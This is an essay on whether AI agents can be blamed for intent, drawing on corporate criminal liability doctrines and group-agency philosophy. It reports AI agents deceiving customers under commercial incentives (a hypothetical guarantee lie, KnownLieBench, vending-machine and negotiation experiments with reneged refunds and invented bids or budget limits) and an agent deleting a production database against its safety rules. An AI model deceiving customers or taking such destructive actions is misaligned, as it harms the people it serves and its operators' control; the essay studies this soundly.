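# Can AI systems be blamed for what they intend, as companies sometimes are?

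## Blame, intent and the comparison with companies

Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have long argued over whether something non-human can be at fault for a wrong, usually taking companies as their example. A company has no brain, yet courts convict companies of crimes that require intent, and some philosophers think an organised group can have intentions distinct from those of its members. AI systems now raise the same question because they negotiate, sell and run software, and some of them deceive people while doing so. When an AI system seems to do wrong on purpose, the fault might lie with the system, with the company that built or deployed it, or with nobody.

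Intent here means acting in order to bring something about. Blame means holding someone at fault for a wrong, which is different from making them pay for a loss.

### A sales agent that lies

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer of washing machines puts an AI system in charge of its customer chat, with a single instruction to raise revenue. A customer asks how long the guarantee on a machine lasts. The system finds in the product record that the guarantee lasts five years and is free. It then tells her that the guarantee runs out after twelve months, and sells her four years of extra cover for $180. Nobody at the retailer told the system to lie, wanted it to lie or foresaw that it would. Who, if anyone, intended to deceive her?

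A model is a program that a company has trained on large amounts of data to produce text or other output in response to what people give it. An AI agent is a model set up to take actions through tools as well as to answer. The one in this case can read product records and charge a card. (Lawyers also use "agent" for someone who acts on another's behalf, and philosophers for anything that acts on goals. Calling the system an AI agent doesn't settle whether it is an agent in either sense.) The developer trains the model and the deployer puts it to use. Here the retailer is the deployer and rents its model from a developer, though one company can be both. The two roles overlap in practice. The commentator Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that application companies, systems integrators and business customers may all do some of the developing, since each can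 control a different part of what the agent does.

The case is invented but plausible. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test that puts eighteen models into customer-service roles. The researchers first checked, with a neutral question, that a model could work out what the customer was owed. They then gave it a private business reason to prefer some other outcome, without telling it to lie. Averaged over all the models, the agents lied in about a quarter of the conversations that counted, but the rates varied widely. GPT-5.5 never lied, Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. The customers were simulated, so the figures don't show what real people lose. But a commercial incentive is evidently enough to make some models lie without being told to.

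Similar behaviour has appeared in simulated shops. Claude Opus 4.6 was told only to maximise its bank balance over a year of running vending machines. It agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then backed out, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a later run in which Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids.

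### Harm, compensation, blame and punishment

Saying that the retailer "is responsible" for the $180 doesn't specify what "responsible" means. The agent's message caused the customer's loss, but causing harm isn't enough to establish blame, since a hailstorm can cause harm without being blameworthy.

Who owes her the money is a separate and mostly easy question. Air Canada's chatbot once told a man who had booked a flight after a death in the family that he could apply for a discount afterwards, under a policy that did not exist. *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) recounts that the airline argued the chatbot was a legal entity in its own right, responsible for what it told people. The tribunal called this argument remarkable and rejected it, without requiring proof that anyone meant to deceive the man. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports more widely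 that when chatbots invent policies, courts, regulators and insurers make businesses pay. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, explains that ordinary agency law already supports this result, because a principal (the party for whom an agent acts) generally answers for misrepresentations that the agent makes within its authority. So the retailer very probably owes the $180, regardless of whether machines have minds.

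Someone can deserve blame without owing compensation. If the customer had checked the product page and refused the extra cover, she would have lost nothing and the retailer would owe her nothing, but a human salesman who told her the same lie would still deserve blame.

Punishment is a penalty that the state imposes for an offence. It usually presupposes blame, but not always. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a model for US states, includes minor offences called violations that generally require no fault. Many blameworthy lies, meanwhile, are not crimes. Criminal law may also be narrower than other forms of liability when AI agents are involved. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, argues that liability under US consumer-protection law extends to what a company's autonomous agents do, while criminal hacking laws may not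 be so broad.

The comparison with companies matters mainly for blame and punishment, then, and much less for the refund.

### Four levels of fault

Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires *mens rea*. The *Model Penal Code* recognises four such states, which OpenCasebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most culpable to least. The Code has legal force only where a legislature adopts it, as New Hampshire's did in the statute set out in the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*. We can see how the levels differ by supposing that the retailer's sales director is under suspicion and varying only what he wants and knows.

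| Level | The Code's test | What the sales director does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is his "conscious object" | Writes "say the guarantee lasts one year" into the agent's instructions, so that customers will believe it and buy cover |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is "practically certain" | Doesn't care what customers believe, but has watched the agent misstate the guarantee in test after test, and launches it |
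| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has read that agents with such instructions often lie, runs no tests, and launches it |
| Negligence | He should be aware of such a risk | Never gives it a thought, though any careful retailer would |

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The Code requires at least recklessness when a statute names no level of culpability, so a director who was only negligent would not be liable.

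In the original case, the director may not meet any of the four levels. He neither wanted nor foresaw the lie, and if he tested the agent properly, he was not negligent either. This becomes harder to argue as evidence accumulates. A director who has read the KnownLieBench results cannot easily claim he never thought of the risk. If he then launches an agent without testing it, he may be reckless rather than only negligent.

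Someone who foresees a side effect without aiming at it causes it knowingly but not purposely. The director who writes the lie into the instructions acts purposely, because his plan fails unless customers believe it. The director who has only watched the tests foresees that customers will be deceived, but he would be just as pleased if they knew the truth and bought the cover anyway. Under the Code, "intentionally" means purposely, so only the director who wrote the lie intends to deceive. American tort law, which governs private claims for harm, defines intent more broadly. As Gervais and Nay note, it can treat a defendant who knew with substantial certainty that harm would follow as having intended it.

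The customer bought the extra cover from the AI agent because she believed something false, so her false belief was a means to the revenue, not a by-product. If the agent has goals and was acting on them, then by the same test it intended to deceive her, even in the narrow sense. But it is far from clear that the agent meets that condition, and the Code is little help in deciding. It says that purpose requires a *conscious* object and that an act is a bodily movement, and its definition of "person" mentions corporations and unincorporated associations but not machines.

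### Inferring intent from conduct

Courts cannot observe a defendant's intent directly, so they infer it from what the defendant did. Gervais and Nay cite two US Supreme Court decisions. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a case about theft of government property, the Court required criminal intent but expected juries to find it in the circumstances. In *Spies v. United States* (1943), a tax case, it allowed juries to infer intent "from any conduct" that reasonably supports the inference. Repeating an act and changing tactics when something gets in the way both count as signs of purpose.

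Gervais and Nay then tested AI agents against that standard. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a small web server while software went missing, permissions failed and files became corrupted. It sometimes gave up, but it never swapped its goal for an easier one. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, one agent was told to keep costs down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay conclude only that the agents behaved in ways from which courts infer purpose in people, whether or not the agents wanted anything. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, built and ran both experiments with little human steering, which is a reason for others to repeat them.

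Inferring intent from conduct is also harder with an AI system. A jury can infer a salesman's intent from his conduct because it already assumes he has a mind, but whether an AI sales agent has one is in dispute. The agent's conduct might still be good evidence, but it would have to support the conclusion that the agent has a mind as well as a conclusion about what it intended.

### The responsibility gap

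Suppose the agent has no intentions and the director took every reasonable care. Then the customer has been deceived and nobody is to blame. Matthias (2004) named this kind of problem in *The responsibility gap*, a paper about machines that learn.

Matthias argues that responsibility depends on control. An operator is responsible for a machine that runs to specification, because the specification lets her predict what it will do. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead. Neither rule fits a machine that rewrites its own rules in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The lift had adjusted its own settings to the building's traffic, and the manufacturer could neither have predicted nor prevented the wait.

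The lift is an imperfect match for the sales agent, because the model behind such an agent typically does not go on learning in this way after its release. But in both cases, nobody wrote the rule the system acted on, and nobody could have identified it in advance. The sales case is also more troubling, because a stuck lift is bad luck, while a lie about a guarantee would be wrong if a person had told it. For the comparison with companies, the relevant kind of "responsibility gap" is a harm that would be blameworthy if a person had done it, but for which no one is fully responsible.

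One reply is to look for fault earlier, in the decision to use the machine. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Gervais and Nay rely mainly on this approach in criminal law. They argue that a company may be reckless if it releases a powerful system into a risky setting without adequate safeguards, even if no one at the company foresaw the precise harm. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further and argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap is not necessarily a problem if it does exist.

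In many cases we can blame someone for an earlier decision, but that person is at fault for something other than the lie. A director who launches an untested agent that then lies to customers has taken a bad risk with them, but he has not lied to them. Whether it is enough to blame him for the risk depends on whether the lie is a further wrong that someone must have committed.

### Persons in law and agents in morality

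Air Canada's argument confused legal personhood with moral agency. Legal personhood is a status the law confers, which allows its holder to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Moral agency is the ability to grasp moral reasons and act on them. A newborn baby is a legal person but not a moral agent. A company is also a legal person, but philosophers disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Gervais and Nay observe that under the law of several US states, an AI system can already run a limited liability company, which is a legal person, without continuous human oversight. Such an arrangement would give the sales agent control of a bank account, but it would not make the agent able to grasp moral reasons.

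Moral agency also requires more than having goals. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List uses "intentional agent" for anything that has belief-like and goal-like states and acts on the two together, and he treats moral agency as a more demanding requirement. A cat stalking a bird is plausibly an intentional agent, but it would not be sensible to blame it.

### Four positions

Philosophers and lawyers have defended four broad answers to cases like that of the sales agent.

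1. An AI system could itself be to blame, if it met the conditions that any responsible agent has to meet; List tentatively defends this.
2. An AI system's aims should count as the intent of the company that uses it; Gervais and Nay hold a version of this for contract and tort, but stop short of it in criminal law.
3. AI systems have no intentions, and the people and companies behind them answer for the risks they create; this is the view of the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay quote.
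4. Neither AI systems nor companies deserve blame, which leaves only individual human beings; Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, whom List cites, argue against the moral responsibility of robots and collective agents alike.

Part of the disagreement is over whether AI systems have intentions. List accepts that some do, while Ayres and Balkin deny it. But someone could agree that the sales agent meant to deceive and still hold that, as with the cat, intent is not enough for blame.

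Proving that the lie traces back to the retailer is hard because no employee intended to deceive. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, seems to expect little difficulty. He objects to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and said in September 2026 that when AI companies had described a system as out of control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions. Brinsa, who reports the remarks, notes that no court has yet endorsed them as law.

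The last question is how far to trust a model's own explanation of what it did. In April 2026 an AI coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds, against its written safety rules, then produced a confession listing the principles it had violated. The washing-machine customer could likewise go back to the chat and ask the agent why it lied, and she would get an answer. That answer might be evidence of what the agent was trying to do, or it might only be the sort of text that usually follows an accusation. Company cases offer little guidance here, because a company can answer only through its people.

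## How courts find intent in a company

A company decides and acts only through people, so a court must settle whose state of mind counts before it can convict a company of a crime that requires intent. It does this with a rule of attribution, which treats one party's act or mental state as another's. Lawyers long doubted that such a rule could work for crime. In the eighteenth century, Lord Chancellor Thurlow complained that corporations "have neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned". *Corporate Criminal Minds* (Diamantis, 2016) describes how courts first held companies liable for failing to act, then for acts that were crimes regardless of intent. Prosecutors did not regularly charge companies with crimes that require a guilty mind until the early twentieth century.

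Most rules that courts now use require a guilty person somewhere inside the company. The rules differ on how senior that person has to be, and a few courts and legislatures have tried to drop the requirement.

### Any employee's intent

The leading American case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had paid a sugar refiner secret rebates that undercut the published freight rates and broke a federal statute, the Elkins Act. The railroad objected that a fine would in effect punish innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The Court saw "every reason in public policy" to punish a company for the knowledge and intent of agents it had given authority.

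Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Courts borrowed it from tort law, where it makes employers pay for harm their employees do at work. A prosecutor has to prove that an employee or other agent committed the crime with the required state of mind, while doing his job and meaning, at least in part, to benefit the company. The court then treats both the act and the intent as the company's. The rule applies whether the employee is the chief executive or a clerk, even if the company had forbidden what he did.

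The benefit to the company can be very small. Diamantis describes how an in-house lobbyist at Sun-Diamond Growers defrauded the company to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends. A federal appeals court remarked in 1998 that the company looked more like a victim than a perpetrator, but upheld its conviction because the lobbyist might also have meant, "however befuddled", to further its interests.

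Federal courts can convict a company based on the guilt of any employee. The *Model Penal Code* proposes a narrower rule for most serious offences, under which the board or a "high managerial agent" must have authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Some states have adopted versions of this rule.

### The directing mind

English judges, by contrast, attributed to a company only the state of mind of its most senior people. The best-known authority for this rule, called the identification doctrine, is *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price, run out of the reduced packets, and charged a customer the full price for an ordinary one. The shop's manager should have noticed but didn't. The offence required no intent, but Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the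 company itself had taken proper care. The judges held that the manager was "another person" and not Tesco itself. They reasoned that a director who runs the business acts as the company, so his state of mind is the company's, while a shop manager only works for it.

Bant, an Australian law professor, writes in *Catching the corporate conscience* that under this doctrine only the state of mind of the board, the managing director, and perhaps a few senior officers or delegates can count as the company's. Even a chief executive's may not. In 2018 the High Court in London held that the dishonesty alleged against two of Barclays' top executives, including its chief executive, could not count as the bank's, because the board had kept the final say over the deal in question. (No court convicted either man.) Bant quotes the criminal lawyer James Gobert's complaint that the doctrine "works best in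 cases where it is needed least". It is easy to apply to a small firm whose owner makes every decision, but much harder to apply to a multinational in which junior staff know what is going on and the board doesn't.

Judges have sometimes relaxed the doctrine when it would defeat the purpose of a statute. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995), two investment managers used their employer's authority to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company. The law required the employer to disclose the purchase, but it did not, because its directors knew nothing about it. The Privy Council, then New Zealand's final court of appeal, held that the managers' knowledge counted as the employer's. A disclosure law would be of little use if a company could avoid it by leaving share purchases to people below the board.

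### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ferry capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer had not made sure he was at his post. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and, as was normal practice, assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. Captains had earlier asked the company for a warning light on the bridge, and some managers on shore had treated the request as a joke. The official inquiry concluded that from top to bottom the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness".

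Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but in 1990 the trial judge directed the jury to acquit it. The jury could have convicted the company only if one person senior enough to count as the company was himself guilty of manslaughter. The evidence did not support that finding against any director or senior manager. The prosecution also could not add everyone's failings together. In an earlier hearing about the inquest, Lord Justice Bingham had rejected that approach, reasoning that evidence against one defendant does not strengthen the case against another.

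Diamantis uses the acquittal as an example of what goes wrong under *respondeat superior*, but the English court applied the identification doctrine, which is narrower. Under *respondeat superior*, American prosecutors could have looked further down the ranks, to the chief officer or the assistant bosun. That might not have helped them much, since no court convicted either man.

Parliament passed the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which lets a jury convict a company without finding any individual guilty. The jury looks at how senior managers organised the company's activities and decides whether the company fell far below the standard it should have met. But the Act covers only deaths, and it concerns gross carelessness rather than intent.

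### The guilty senior manager

For crimes of intent, Parliament still requires a guilty person, but it has widened the set of people whose guilt can count as the company's. In 2023, the Home Office called the existing law on companies and economic crime "not fit for purpose" (Home Office, 2023). Later that year, Parliament enacted section 196 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which attributes criminal liability for economic crimes to certain bodies. Horder (2025), in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, calls the Act Parliament's first significant change to the common-law rules on corporate crime.

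Under section 196, a company was also guilty of a listed economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. The list included theft, false accounting and conspiracy to defraud. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in deciding how all or a substantial part of the company's activities are run, or in running them. The manager in the Tesco case, who ran one shop among hundreds, would hardly qualify, but the head of a national sales division very likely would.

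Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026. The test for a senior manager is the same, but it now applies to every offence in the United Kingdom, with an exception for some conduct wholly abroad. The law firm Osborne Clarke advises in *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) that a manager's real influence over decisions matters more than his job title. It also warns that a company can be liable when it is itself the victim of the manager's crime. This goes further than the American rule, which requires the employee to have meant to benefit the company at least a little. Hargreaves points out in *Section 250* (2026) that there is no defence of reasonable procedures, so a company with an excellent compliance programme can still be guilty.

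The *Herald* prosecution would still have failed under the reform. Under section 250, a company commits an offence only if a senior manager commits it, with whatever state of mind it requires. If ten managers are each a little at fault but none of them commits the offence, the section does not make the company guilty.

### Adding up what employees know

American courts have been more willing than English ones to combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time using several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank filed no reports, although federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and made it a crime to wilfully fail to do so. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another part,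 the bank knew both. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their employees when they divide up work.

The crime also required wilfulness, which the jury could not establish by combining different employees' states of mind. It had to find either that some employee had wilfully failed to file the reports, or that the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. The case is therefore good authority for pooling employees' knowledge, but it gives only weak support for pooling their intent.

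One reason to treat knowledge and intent differently is that pooling what employees know can give a fuller picture of the facts without revealing any plan to deceive. Suppose the washing-machine retailer's product team knows the guarantee lasts five years, while its web designer, working from an old brochure, writes that it lasts one. If we pool what these employees know, the retailer knows both the true length of the guarantee and what its website tells customers. Yet neither the product team nor the designer wanted to mislead anybody. A plan to deceive would require someone, or something, to put the facts together and act on them.

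A federal trial court in Pennsylvania took this view in *United States v. LBS Bank* (1990), holding that a court may aggregate employees' knowledge but not their specific intent. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was stricter in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case. It refused to let a jury find even guilty knowledge by combining information that innocent employees held separately.

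The case for pooling employees' knowledge is strongest where a company keeps its staff apart so that none of them will see the whole scheme. But somebody probably designed that arrangement, and that person's intent can be attributed to the company in the ordinary way. If nobody designed it and the company just didn't care, "flagrant indifference" describes its fault more accurately than intent does. Diamantis thinks the collective knowledge doctrine only makes the problems of *respondeat superior* worse.

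### Corporate culture

Australia's federal Criminal Code allows a court to convict a company without finding a guilty individual at the top. Where an offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 requires courts to attribute that state of mind to a company that authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. The prosecution can prove authorisation or permission through the board or a senior manager. It can also do so by showing that the company's corporate culture encouraged, tolerated or led to breaches of the law in question, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. "Culture" includes attitudes, policies, rules and regular practices, across the company or in the part where the offence took place. According to Bant, the drafters drew the idea from the academic work of Pamela Bucy, Peter French and Brent Fisse.

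This route still requires a human act, because under section 12.2 an employee, agent or officer must have carried out the physical part of the offence. But that person's superiors need not have intended anything. The most questionable part is that a court can convict a company of an intentional crime on proof that it failed to maintain a culture of compliance, which sounds like negligence. Prosecutors have rarely relied on the provision, so courts have had few chances to say how far it goes.

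### Reading intent from a system

Culture is also hard to prove, and Bant has proposed something more definite. On her model, called systems intentionality, a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices. She observes that people use recipes, maps and notes to help them remember and decide. A company has no memory of its own, so it has to rely on set methods to keep its staff working towards the same ends as people come and go. If a court can identify the method a company really uses, it can ask what outcome that method is built to produce. On Bant's model, the company intends that outcome.

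A practice that developed without anyone's approval also counts, so the written rules are not decisive. Bant holds that a system both reveals and embodies the company's intention, so the court does not have to infer a further mental state behind it. She applies the same analysis where automated processes have replaced people.

Two judges used reasoning of this kind in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a civil case about Captain Cook College, which sold online diplomas. The college paid outside recruiters a commission for each student who stayed enrolled past a cut-off date two weeks into a unit. After that date, the student owed the government the course fee plus 20%, and the college kept the fee. Some recruiters tricked people into enrolling, and others signed up people who could not have done the course.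 The college had two safeguards against this. Its staff phoned each applicant when the recruiter wasn't there, and before the cut-off they withdrew students who had not engaged with the course and could not be reached.

In September 2015, when enrolments were falling and recruiters were complaining, the college dropped both safeguards. Its monthly revenue from the government scheme rose from A$326,125 in August to about A$18.9 million in December. About 6,000 students enrolled in that period and passed the first cut-off, and 86.5 per cent of them never opened the online learning system.

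The college argued that it had never intended its recruiters to misbehave. Justice Gordon replied that corporations "'think' and act through systems". The college knew that its safeguards kept out people who should not have been enrolled, and it removed those safeguards to increase revenue. She inferred from the design of the new system that the college meant those people to stay enrolled.

Edelman J reached a similar result, but he called a company a construct and its "actions" and "intentions" a device for understanding legal rules. He applied the same test he would apply to a person. Under that test, someone intends the end he has chosen and any means he has chosen to reach it. A man who boards a plane to Manchester to escape pursuit intends to travel to Manchester, even if it's the last place he wants to be. Foreseeing a result is only evidence that someone chose it. Edelman J found that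 the college intended more unsuitable enrolments and more misconduct by recruiters as means to higher profits. The regulator did not have to prove that any individual had chosen those means.

His finding is more convincing about the unsuitable students than about the misconduct. The college made much of its extra money from people whom it would previously have withdrawn, so keeping them enrolled was how the plan worked. Misconduct looks more like a side effect, because the plan would presumably have worked just as well if honest recruiters had brought in the same numbers. Gageler CJ (the Chief Justice) and Jagot J accepted that intending misconduct differs from intending to profit from enrolments in a business where misconduct was common. But they rejected the college's argument because conduct can be unconscionable under Australian consumer law without any intention that the misconduct occur.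 Two more judges agreed on this, so four of the seven decided the point without needing to find intent.

The judgment's value as a precedent is therefore uncertain. Steward J adopted Gordon J's reasons, and Beech-Jones J agreed with her account of the general idea but not with her application of it to the college. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts both as supporters and argues that English courts are already moving the same way in cases about the duties of parent companies, though those are negligence cases and don't depend on intent. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says only that the two judges arguably endorsed the reasoning, and accepts that the court's support for her model was partial.

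The facts were not a hard test of the model either, because a court that needed a human being with the relevant state of mind could probably have found one. Key staff at the college knew about the dangers, and its chief executive admitted before the trial that he had been knowingly involved. The High Court of Australia also held a senior executive of the parent company liable as an accessory, and Edelman J found that he had himself intended the means by which profits would rise.

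In the ferry disaster, by contrast, the practice of assuming that the doors were shut was dangerous, but its purpose was not to sink ships, and the company gained nothing when one sank. Systems intentionality might support a finding that the company was reckless, since captains had asked for warning lights, but it would not support a finding that it intended anyone to die. If courts treated every foreseeable result of a system as intended, they would treat carelessness as intent. Edelman J guards against this by requiring that the result be a chosen end or means.

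### Judging a company as a jury judges a person

Diamantis proposes that courts stop looking for a guilty employee. He objects that *respondeat superior* leads them to convict the wrong companies. A company like the ferry operator escapes because no single employee is at fault enough to be guilty, while a company like Sun-Diamond is convicted because of an employee who was cheating it. Jurors would instead consider what the company did and the circumstances, then decide which state of mind best explains its conduct, much as they would for an individual. He relies on cognitive science research suggesting that people ordinarily use the same mental processes to judge groups and individuals.

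The Supreme Court's reasoning in 1909 partly answers the objection. Companies carried on most of the country's business, and the Court thought that if they could not commit crimes of intent, the government would lose its only effective means of controlling them. A rule that attributes any employee's guilt to the company is crude, but it is easy to apply and gives companies a strong reason to supervise their staff. Prosecutors can also decline to charge a company that was really the victim, but this is not much protection. The Sun-Diamond court observed that only prosecutors' good judgement keeps deceived companies from being charged, and it thought the prosecutors in that case had judged badly.

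This defence of the American rule does nothing for cases like the ferry. The more serious objection to Diamantis's own proposal is that the research he cites concerns how people judge companies, and people may judge them wrongly. A jury that has just heard how 193 passengers and crew died may find a guilty mind in a company that was only badly organised. Diamantis can answer that juries also make mistakes about individuals. With an individual, though, nobody doubts that there is a mind to be mistaken about, and Diamantis deliberately takes no position on what companies really are. Bant's model gives a jury something more specific to examine, because the prosecution has to identify a system and show what it was built to do. (Philosophers who doubt that companies can be guilty of anything would reject both proposals.)

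### The washing-machine retailer under each rule

The guilty person's seniority makes a large difference. Suppose someone at the retailer secretly writes the lie about the guarantee into the sales agent's instructions to sell more cover. If a junior copywriter does it, an American court can attribute his intent to the retailer, but an English court cannot. If the sales director does it, the retailer is guilty under section 250 as well, because he runs a substantial part of the business. Under the identification doctrine alone, the retailer would probably be innocent unless the board had given him full control over sales.

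The table applies each rule to the original case, in which no human intended or foresaw the lie.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Is a guilty human needed? | Result in the original case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Respondeat superior* (US) | Any employee or agent doing his job, partly for the company's benefit | Yes | No employee meant to deceive, so the court has no intent to attribute |
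| Identification doctrine (England) | The board and the few people who have its full authority | Yes | The same |
| Section 250 (UK) | A senior manager who commits the offence himself | Yes | The sales director committed no offence, so neither did the retailer |
| Collective knowledge (US) | All the employees together | Not for knowledge, but usually for intent | The retailer knows the guarantee lasts five years, but no employee knows what the agent is telling customers |
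| Corporate culture (Australia) | The board, a senior manager, or the company through its culture | Not a guilty one, though an employee, agent or officer must have done the act | Possible if the retailer tolerated misleading sales, but a court would first have to treat the AI system's message as the act of an employee, agent or officer |
| Systems intentionality (Bant) | The company, through the systems it uses | No | Depends on the system: an order to raise revenue with no check on honesty suggests carelessness, while keeping the agent running after complaints would be better evidence of intent |
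| Diamantis's proposal, which no court has adopted | The company, as the jury judges it | No | Carelessness explains the retailer's conduct better than a wish to deceive |

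## The argument that groups have intentions of their own

A court can attribute intent to a company without deciding whether the company really has any. Several philosophers go further and think a company can have real intentions of its own, even to do something that none of its people wants.

### French's decision structures

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French made a well-known early case that groups have intentions of their own. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher Donald Davidson, that a single event can fit several descriptions and a person is its agent if he did it intentionally under at least one of them. For example, a man who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar he doesn't know is there. Alerting the burglar is still his act, because it is the same act as flipping the switch and lighting the room, which he did intentionally.

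French argued that every company has an internal decision structure. It consists of an organisational chart, which sets out who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. When people act within the structure and in line with company policy, we can redescribe what they do as the company's act, done for the company's reasons.

Suppose the washing-machine retailer's three directors vote to open a shop in Leeds. One wants to live nearer her mother, and the other two owe the chairman a favour. But the proposal came to the board as a plan to increase sales, and the board passed it under its usual rules. On French's account, the retailer intentionally opened the shop to increase sales, even though no director voted for that reason.

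Critics objected that companies often don't make decisions the way their organizational charts and rules prescribe. Bant's model accounts for this by counting established practices as well as written rules. A harder problem is that a rule can justify describing a group as having an intention without giving the group a mind. Under the rules of a raffle, pulling a ticket from a drum counts as choosing the winner, but the raffle has no desire for any particular person to win.

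In the 1970s, the philosopher Anthony Quinton called all talk of group minds "plainly metaphorical", in a passage quoted in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003). In his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is just to say that all or most industrial workers are. To answer this basic individualist objection, a defender of group intentions needs a case in which the group's attitude differs from its members' attitudes.

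### The safety committee

A hypothetical company has a policy of recalling a product if, and only if, the product is dangerous and a fix is feasible. A committee of three has to apply the policy.

| Member | Is the product dangerous? | Is a fix feasible? | Should the company recall it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

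Each member's views are consistent. But if the committee adopts the majority view in every column, it will hold that the product is dangerous, that a fix is feasible and that there should be no recall, which contradicts the policy.

The committee can avoid this problem by voting only on the recall, which then fails two to one. Or it can vote on the two premises and apply the policy to the results, in which case the company recalls the product even though B and C both think it shouldn't.

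List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces the problem to work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges, and notes a similar example published in 1921. Pettit and others saw that the problem could affect any group that has to decide connected questions, and it became known as the discursive dilemma.

Pettit argues that a company would tie itself to its premises, rather than just vote on the recall, because groups with a purpose build up a record. Suppose the committee found in March that the product was dangerous and told the regulator so. In June it found that a fix was feasible. By September the two findings and the policy require a recall, whatever the members would now prefer. The company could reopen one of the findings, and Pettit accepts that groups sometimes do this. But a group that revised its record whenever the consequences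 were unwelcome could not pursue any purpose for long, and nobody would trust what it said.

In the safety committee, at least A wants the recall. Pettit has a starker example, in which three employees who own their firm consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can all bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise passes two to one, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If they have agreed to follow the votes on the premises, the chair can announce that the group intends to forgo the rise, even though no member intends it at that moment.

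Quinton's analysis doesn't fit this case. "The firm intends to forgo the rise" can't be short for "most of the employees intend to", because none of them does. Pettit also considers the complaint that he is counting the same people twice, once as individuals and once as a group. He accepts that the group could not exist without its members, but he counts it separately because it forms attitudes that can differ from all of theirs.

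### Why no better voting rule solves the problem

It would be natural to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this won't help. They considered groups of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate propositions and whether both are true together. They asked for a procedure that meets three conditions:

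- It works for any combination of views, so long as each member's own views are complete and logically consistent.
- It treats members equally, so that it makes no difference who holds which view.
- It treats propositions equally. The group's judgment on each one depends only on what members think about that one, and the same standard applies to all of them.

No procedure can meet all three and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes whatever follows from them.

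The safety committee shows why. Two of its three members believe the product is dangerous, two believe a fix is feasible, and two deny that the product is both dangerous and fixable. If the procedure treats members and propositions equally, these three claims must get the same verdict because they have the same level of support. Accepting all three is contradictory. Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because the committee would have to hold that the product is safe, that no fix is feasible, and that the product is both dangerous and fixable. The same thing can happen in any larger committee with an odd number of members, since adding pairs of people, one who accepts both premises and one who accepts neither, keeps support for the three claims equal. With an even number, a tied vote on a single premise causes the trouble, since the premise and its denial then have equal support.

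A group therefore has to give something up. If it insists on unanimity, it will leave many questions undecided. If it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion from them, it no longer treats all propositions alike, and if it gives one person the final say, it no longer treats members alike. List and Pettit remark that company directors often have the implicit authority to keep the company's views consistent. This limits how much we can learn about real companies from the theorem. If a chief executive decides everything, the company's view is hers, and Quinton's approach needs only a small change to account for it.

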